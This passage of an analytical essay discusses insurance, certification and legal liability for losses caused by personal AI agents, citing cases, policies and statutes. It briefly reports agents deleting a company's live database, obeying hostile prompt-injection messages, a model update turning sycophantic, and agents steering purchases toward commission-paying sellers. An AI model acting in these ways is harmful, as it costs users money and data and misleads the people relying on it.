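| Obeying a hostile message | Not reliably | Sometimes | No, because attackers reuse messages |

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that this won't work well for agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Last year's claims came from weaker agents doing smaller jobs. They propose that insurers estimate the probability of a loss (p) from tests of normal use, and the largest plausible loss (L) from deliberate attempts to break the system.

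A realistic-usage test would then let an insurer estimate an upper bound on the expected loss, as it does for a user, with the same uncertainty. The grocery agent's 3,000 clean orders supported an estimate of at most $100 a year. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be only $10, and an insurer that charged for the upper bound would charge ten times too much. Users who knew their agent was reliable would refuse to pay, leaving the insurer with the riskier customers, a problem insurers call adverse selection.

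**Proof of loss.** Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps producing plausible wrong output instead of crashing, so the customer may never make a claim. Without good logs, it is also often impossible to tell whether the underlying model made an error or the business using it set it up badly, and a policy may cover only one of these.

**Moral hazard.** People who have insurance may take less care, and Lijo's model of a reviewer who checks drafts shows how large the effect could be. The reviewer stopped checking once the chance of a remaining error fell to κ/(c − R), or about 0.85%. If insurance paid for 80% of the cost of a missed error, c would fall from 600 minutes to 120 and the threshold would rise to

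5/(120 − 10) ≈ 4.5%.

If the agent made errors in 10% of drafts, the reviewer would let through 45 errors per 1,000 drafts, up from 8.5. The insurer would then have to raise the premium or make the reviewer bear more of the loss.

Collateral deals with the provider's carelessness in the same way, since a provider with $1 at stake has some reason to get Andy's exchange right. An insurer can also supervise the agent directly. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

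Besides making victims less careful, insurance can encourage criminals. Trout and colleagues mention this effect in cyber insurance, and it could apply to prompt injection if attackers learned which agents had generous cover.

### When one fault hits every user

Suppose an insurer covers a million users of the same agent, and each user has a 0.1% chance a year of losing $500. The insurer expects 1,000 claims, or $500,000 a year. If the failures are independent, total losses will stay between about $470,000 and $530,000 in 19 years out of 20. An annual premium of 60 cents per user would bring in $600,000 and leave a comfortable margin.

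If the provider released a faulty update that made every user's agent lose $500, the claims would come to $500 million, a thousand times the usual total. At a surplus of $100,000 a year, the insurer would need 5,000 years to save that much. Even if such an update came only once a century, it would add $5 million a year to average claims, ten times the cost of all ordinary failures.

The insurer could hold $500 million in reserve, but if keeping that capital available costs 5% a year, the annual bill is $25 million, or $25 per user. Users would be paying this mainly to protect themselves against something that had probably never happened.

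Each user still loses only $500. But if everyone claimed at once, an insurer with $50 million could pay just 10 cents on the dollar, so r would fall to 0.1. Insurance can therefore make harm look bounded when the bound holds only if failures are independent.

Agent failures can be correlated for several reasons. Three companies supply over 80% of the market for the underlying models, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on. A single court ruling could also make many businesses liable at once. According to an industry report in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, one AI failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders across several kinds of insurance.

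An update can change every user's agent without anyone seeing it as a fault at first. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because the model had become sycophantic. An update that changed how readily a model spends money could spread just as fast.

Developers and providers have some defences. Many developers keep a second company's model ready in case the first fails, and providers can fix known faults quickly. A provider could also release each update to 1% of its users first. If somebody noticed the fault at that stage, the million users would lose $5 million in total instead of $500 million. This works for missing money but not for a fault that nobody notices.

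Trout and colleagues think that correlated losses are low or manageable for now but expect that to change quickly. So far, insurers have mostly responded with low coverage limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues also recommend that policies exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, at least until insurers understand the risk better. This keeps the insurer solvent but leaves policyholders without cover for a fault that affects all of them.

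### Policies on sale

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies that were written for other purposes and neither include nor exclude AI (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). A business with such a policy may not know whether it is covered for an AI error until it makes a claim.

Insurers have begun to remove this silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a business's general liability policy with this exclusion does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal or advertising injury caused by generative AI. The Insurance Services Office is considering further exclusions, including one for agents. The broker Marsh objected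 in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes.

Cyber insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of PocketOS, whose agent deleted the company's live database. Cyber policies are generally written for attacks by intruders, but this agent belonged to the company and used valid credentials. Even a policy that mentions AI may cap AI losses well below its overall limit, for example at $500,000 in a $5 million policy.

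A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI errors:

- **Munich Re** covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million.
- **Armilla**, which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched its liability policy in April 2025. Armilla says that it raised its limits to $25 million in January 2026.
- **Cowbell** has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses. It will be available from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.
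- **Harbor** quotes prices in Mexico of 1% to 5% of the insured sum a year, with a minimum of about 190,000 pesos, according to Expansión's *Ya existen pólizas de seguro para las alucinaciones de la IA* (2026).

Cowbell's policy comes closest to covering the mistakes a personal agent makes. It can cover misdirected payments, actions the agent took without the required approval, and runaway usage charges. In one of its examples, an agent pays cancelled orders and pays some suppliers twice, and a supplier then goes bankrupt and can't return all the money. But Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which in the United States generally means no state guarantee fund will pay claims if the insurer fails.

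Armilla's policy could exclude many ordinary errors. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, Armilla said when the policy launched that it would have covered Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a discount, only if the chatbot had performed well below expectations. If a business expects its agent to get 2% of orders wrong and it does, those errors would not seem to qualify. The policy is more useful when an agent suddenly gets worse than when it fails at the rate its test predicted.

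All these limits are small compared with the losses from a correlated failure. If a fault hit a million users at once, Munich Re's maximum of $50 million would come to $50 per user, a tenth of each user's loss.

### Certification and claims data

An insurer can reduce its uncertainty by requiring an agent to pass an independent test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines audits and insurance with AIUC-1, its standard for agents. Fortune (2025) reported that auditors try to make an agent fail, invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, and that the price of insurance reflects how safe the agent is.

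To be certified under AIUC-1, an agent must meet set scores in tests that auditors run every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. The standard requires safeguards against invented facts, such as filters that check an answer against its sources. ISO 42001, a broader international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention invented facts.

This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, three of whom, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose the conflict and name some drawbacks of AIUC-1, including that it is burdensome and changes often. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud services. A certificate can therefore show that a business has set up its agent carefully, but it provides little information about the chance of a fault that affects every certified agent built on the same model.

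The best evidence for or against this would be data on how many policies insurers have sold, how many customers have claimed and how much the insurers paid. Trout and colleagues say data on the cost of AI incidents is scarce, and they know of hardly any public database that gives exact sums. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, reported in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. This shows that such losses happen, but not how often or how large they are.

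Lawsuit counts are a poor measure of how risky each use of AI is. Lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978% in the United States from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), but ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021 and usage has grown enormously since. AIUC tried to adjust for that growth by comparing an index of AI incidents with an index of usage. Incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly, which matters more to an insurer than the fall in the incident rate.

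### Cover for private individuals

The policies described above are for businesses. Most households could not afford Harbor's minimum premium of 190,000 pesos. At Harbor's highest rate of 5%, that premium buys 3.8 million pesos of cover, far more than anybody needs for an agent that buys groceries. A small claim may also cost more to investigate than it is worth, so an insurer has little reason to sell a household a separate policy for mistakes such as ordering the wrong shoes.

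The freelance designer is a small business and could ask Cowbell for a quote, but it's doubtful that the policy would pay for the missing clause. The client's $200,000 claim would be about the design, and the agent's omission would matter only because it left the designer without a limit on liability. The designer should ask the insurer about this exact case before relying on the policy.

Individuals are more likely to get cover as part of another product, as American Express has promised for some purchases, or through a small premium on each transaction, as Andy did. A provider could also buy one policy for all its users and include the cost in the subscription. For the million users with a 0.1% chance of losing $500, ordinary claims would cost 50 cents per user a year. The provider would still have to find an insurer to cover a fault that affected every user, or tell users that the policy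 excludes it.

A provider's liability insurance could help users indirectly by making the provider better able to compensate them. But the insurance pays only if the provider is legally responsible for the loss.

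## Holding someone liable for an agent's mistakes

Insurance repays users after an agent fails. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can also make failures rarer, because a provider that has to pay for its agent's mistakes saves money by preventing them. The provider then decides how much testing is worthwhile, and nobody has to prove beforehand that the agent is safe.

### Why a liable provider takes more care

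The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, describes the standard model. Let x be what the provider spends on care, p(x) the chance of a failure, which falls as x rises, and L the loss. The best level of care minimises the total cost,

x + p(x)·L.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The provider's costs are then also x + p(x)·L, so its cheapest choice is best for everyone.

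Suppose that each year 1% of an agent's users lose $500 because it pays the wrong person, an average loss of $5 per user. Checking payees' names would cost the provider $2 per user and cut the average loss to $1. The provider's yearly cost per user depends on how much of the losses it has to pay:

| Share of losses the provider pays | Cost without the check | Cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | $3.00 |
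| 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $2.20 |
| None | $0 | $2.00 |

The check costs $2 per user and is worth $4 per user to the public, but the provider gains from installing it only if the provider pays for more than half of the losses.

Most accident law instead uses a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. A provider might install the check to meet that standard, but a user who loses $500 despite the check then gets nothing. Courts also have no settled rule for how many realistic orders a careful provider should test.

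Users can take precautions too, and the easiest is often a spending cap. A user who expects full compensation has less reason to set one. Shavell addresses this by letting the injurer avoid paying when the victim was careless. A court could reasonably refuse full damages to somebody who gave an untried agent access to $50,000.

### Shavell's four considerations

Safety regulation sometimes controls a risk better than liability does. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm they cause, whether they can escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

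Liability has an advantage over regulation when private parties understand a risk better than the regulator does. A provider can read its agent's logs and rerun its tests after every update, while a regulator's rulebook could be several models out of date. This favours liability for ordinary mistakes. Users know much less than the provider, since a household can't measure a one-in-a-thousand failure rate from its own shopping. If users knew the risk perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous agent, and the provider would have reason to improve it even without lawsuits.

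**Ability to pay.** A large provider can easily repay the $2,000 that its agent sent to the wrong roofer. A start-up that builds an agent on somebody else's model might not survive a fault that affects every user. In the insurer's example, a once-a-century fault that cost a million users $500 each did an average of $5 million of harm a year. A start-up with only $5 million in assets could repay each user at most $5, so the risk costs it an average of only $50,000 a year. It would save money by not buying a safeguard that cost $100,000 a year and prevented the fault entirely.

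Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Possible responses include requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets and extending liability to another party with some control over the firm. For a personal agent, that party might be the company that supplies the model.

An injurer can escape liability if victims can't trace the harm to it, or if each loss is smaller than the cost of suing. A mistaken bank transfer leaves a record with a date and an amount, but users usually have no such evidence that a recommendation was biased.

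Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. At that rate, recovering $80 for the wrong shoes through the courts would use up at least another $80, far more than a simple return costs. But liability incurs most of these costs only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator may have to inspect providers whose agents work well.

Shavell argues that the case for liability must rest largely on the harm it prevents, because insurance can compensate people much more cheaply than liability can. By that standard, the name check matters more than the $500 refund.

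### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Liability worked well in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt booked flights to and from Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot wrongly indicated that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which allowed no claims after travel.

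Moffatt applied within a week, but Air Canada refused a refund. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which consisted of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for the tribunal's fees.

Each of Shavell's considerations favoured liability. Air Canada controlled the chatbot, was in the best position to find the error, and could afford to pay. It could hardly escape the claim, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply and an email in which an airline representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words". The case was also cheap, because Moffatt had no lawyer and the tribunal decided on the documents without an oral hearing, though the money still came 15 months after the flights.

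Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The decision is of limited help to users of personal agents. It doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot belonged to the airline. If Moffatt's own agent had misread a correct page, the airline would have done nothing wrong, and Moffatt would have had to pursue the agent's provider. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract but never produced the relevant terms, a mistake that a provider is unlikely to repeat.

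### A $40 overpayment that nobody notices

Suppose an agent buys its user a $140 coffee machine that earns the provider a commission, when a $100 machine would have been just as good. The user has lost $40 to commercial steering and will probably never know.

Even a user who became suspicious would have little reason to sue. Moffatt had to show that the claim was more likely true than not. An audit of steering might show only a 20% chance that a particular purchase was affected, as in the earlier example of the trainers, which would not meet that standard. A tribunal fee like Moffatt's would also exceed the amount in dispute.

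If the same thing happens a million times, users lose $40 million. At a 10% commission, the provider earns $14 million. If one user in 1,000 sues and wins, the provider pays $40,000 in damages, which has almost no effect on its profits.

Shavell's remedy for injurers who often escape liability is to raise damages. If victims recover damages in only a fraction q of cases, each successful claim for a loss L should pay L/q, so that the provider's expected payment per case equals L. Here q is 0.001, so each successful user would receive $40,000 for a $40 overpayment. A court is unlikely to award that much, and an award that large would attract false claims.

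#### Class actions

A class action combines many small claims into one, so a few lawyers and experts can act for everyone. It also suits statistical evidence, because the experts needn't show which purchases were steered if they can show how many were and estimate the average loss.

In the United States, a provider's terms may prevent users from bringing a class action. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require American consumers to waive that right and take most disputes to private arbitration. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but this may not restore their right to join a class action, because the waiver is a separate clause. They can still bring individual claims in small-claims court.

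Under OpenAI's terms, if at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar arbitration claims within 90 days, the arbitrator handles them in batches of up to 50. A full batch of $40 claims would total $2,000, which wouldn't pay for much expert analysis. These terms illustrate the obstacles to holding someone liable, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI steers its users.

A class action also can't begin until somebody discovers the steering.

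#### Regulators

A regulator can act without waiting for victims to notice their losses. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law and can also order it to compensate customers. If the CMA had a one-in-four chance of catching the coffee-machine scheme, a $160 million fine would make the expected penalty equal the $40 million of harm. Under the 10% limit, the CMA could impose that fine only on a company with turnover of at least $1.6 billion.

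In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses, such as retailers, that use agents to deal with customers. A business is responsible for its agent's conduct just as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A shop whose agent wrongly refused refunds could not avoid liability by blaming the software company.

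In one of the CMA's examples, a comparison service uses an agent much like a personal shopping agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers. A provider that hid its commission on the coffee machine would therefore be taking a serious legal risk in Britain. But disclosure might not change what people buy, since labels did little to protect the e-book buyers.

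The guidance is the CMA's view of the law, and a court could disagree. But Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA is concerned people may delegate purchases in ways they can no longer easily scrutinise.

Regulators also make mistakes, particularly when they know less than the companies they supervise. Shavell (1983) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using liability and regulation together generally works better than relying on either alone. For personal agents, liability seems better suited to wrong payments and deleted files, and regulation to steering.

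### What providers' terms leave users

Users who do notice a loss may still recover very little. OpenAI offers its service to American consumers "as is" and makes them responsible for their use of its output. It caps its total liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, and excludes indirect losses and lost data.

A user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $2,000 sent to the wrong roofer, so r would be no more than 0.12. A user on a free plan could recover $100. The cap also weakens the provider's reason to prevent the loss. In the name-check example, a $100 limit on each $500 loss means the provider pays only 20%, even if every victim claims, and saves $1.20 per user by leaving the check out. Raising the limit to $240 would bring the provider's share to 48%, still slightly too low to make the check worthwhile for the provider.

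Other companies' terms are similar. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties agents could owe their users, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four left most of the risk with the user, and paying for a better plan made no material difference. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services as they applied to European consumers in November 2025. None of the providers promised that its service would be accurate, stable or suitable for a particular purpose, and all disclaimed warranties. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms may be unfair under European consumer law, partly because they give users responsibilities they can't realistically fulfil.

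That objection is stronger for agents than for chatbots. OpenAI requires users to evaluate output before they use it. A user can do this with a drafted letter, but if an agent sends money without asking, the user has nothing to evaluate until the money is gone.

Because of these caps, a user can't count on recovering a large loss from the provider. Some places restrict such clauses, according to OpenAI's own terms, and a provider may still compensate a customer it wants to keep.

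### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires the developer of a defective AI system to pay for some kinds of harm the defect causes, even if the developer took reasonable care. No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet.

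The Directive covers only some losses, though, and most of a personal agent's financial mistakes fall outside it. The table assumes in each case that the user can show the agent was defective.

| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Buys cereal that puts an allergic child in hospital | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a family's photos | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
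| Deletes a designer's client files | No, because the designer uses them for work |
| Sends $2,000 to the wrong person | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Buys an overpriced coffee machine | No, for the same reason |
| Shares tax returns through a public link | Not by itself, though data-protection law may help |

A single mistake doesn't prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A provider could argue that an agent that wrongly deletes one folder in 100,000 is as safe as anyone can expect. Tests of realistic usage might then become evidence in court, and the user would want to know whether those tests resembled the task that went wrong.

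The user doesn't have to reconstruct how the model works. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect was likely.

A provider's liability doesn't shrink because a third party exploited a weakness in its product, which could matter for prompt injection. The provider can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence looks weak because researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022. A user whose agent obeyed a hostile message and erased the family photos might therefore have a good claim.

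Victims also have much longer to claim under the Directive than to dispute a card payment. They have three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, with an overall limit of ten years for most claims. A user who finds the photos missing after eight months can still claim, although the backup may be gone.

Agents already on the market remain under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A large enough update can bring an older agent under the new rules.

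### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the law as a simple but powerful guardrail.

California's prohibition would block a version of Air Canada's argument, but the law firm Baker Botts rightly calls it narrow. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't foresee the harm, or blame someone else. For example, a provider could say that the user gave the agent a vague instruction and too much money. The user also needs legal grounds for the claim and faces the liability cap in the provider's terms.

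The law applies to people who use AI as well as those who build it. If a Californian's agent sends a neighbour's medical report to the wrong address and the neighbour sues, the user can't defend themselves simply by saying the agent acted on its own.

### Running an open-weight model at home

A user who runs an open-weight model avoids the provider's commissions, but may have no provider to sue if the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong person. One group may have released the model, another may have written the software that connects it to a bank, and the user may have written the prompt that led to the mistake.

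The new European rules don't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so they don't cover a volunteer who puts an agent program online for free. It is less clear whether they cover a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. The model may not count as open-source software if its licence restricts what people can do with it, and the company may be acting commercially. The rules do apply if the company supplies the software in exchange for money, or for personal data that it uses for purposes such as advertising.

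A user who retrains the model has a further difficulty. The developer could argue that the defect arose after the model left its control.

American Express's promised cover applies only to registered agents, so the user of a home-run agent may have only an ordinary card dispute.

| Loss | Agent from a commercial provider | Agent the user runs at home |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shoes that the shop will take back | Refund from the shop | The same |
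| Wrong shoes on final sale | Possible cover from American Express, if it goes live | An ordinary dispute, which may fail |
| $2,000 to the wrong person, in the US | At most $240 from the provider in the earlier example | Probably nothing, unless the recipient returns it |
| Deleted family photos, in the EU | Full compensation if the agent was defective | Probably nothing if all the software was free and non-commercial |
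| Overpriced coffee machine | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, but no commission to encourage it |

An American who uses an agent mainly to shop may lose little from the change. The user gives up a claim that the provider's terms already limit to a few hundred dollars, and avoids steering that could cost $140 a year in the earlier example. A European family with 15 years of photos on the same computer gives up much more, and should make a backup that the agent can't reach.

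### Who could fill the gap

A company could sell a ready-made agent built on an open model and accept responsibility for it. In Europe, the company would be liable for defects in the free software in its agent, even though the volunteers who wrote that software would not. Users could still inspect the model and its instructions. Loyal Agents points out that the company can accept contractual duties to its customers, such as loyalty or disclosing conflicts of interest, even if the model's developer accepts none. The contract could also forbid commissions, so that users would regain recourse without being steered towards sellers that pay the company. A small company might still be unable to pay after a widespread fault, so customers would want to know that it had insurance.

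Home insurers could also cover an agent's mistakes. They could test a particular version of an open model and cover only that version, since no provider can update it without the user's knowledge. They would probably also require the agent to use a low-balance account, which would keep claims small enough for an ordinary household policy.

European governments may also use existing compensation schemes, or create new ones, for people harmed by defective products when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. The European Union prefers schemes that don't rely on public revenue. A levy on commercial AI services could pay for one, though customers might object to covering people who chose not to use those services. A government would also have to decide whether the scheme should cover free software, which the Directive leaves out.

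Card issuers could help without accepting much extra risk. An issuer has good reason not to reimburse every mistake by an agent that a user runs at home, because a dishonest user could tell the agent to break its limits and then claim a refund. But the issuer could let the user approve a merchant and a maximum price on a phone, then decline any payment that didn't match. That check works regardless of who wrote the agent, and it stops the wrong purchase before anyone has to pay for it.
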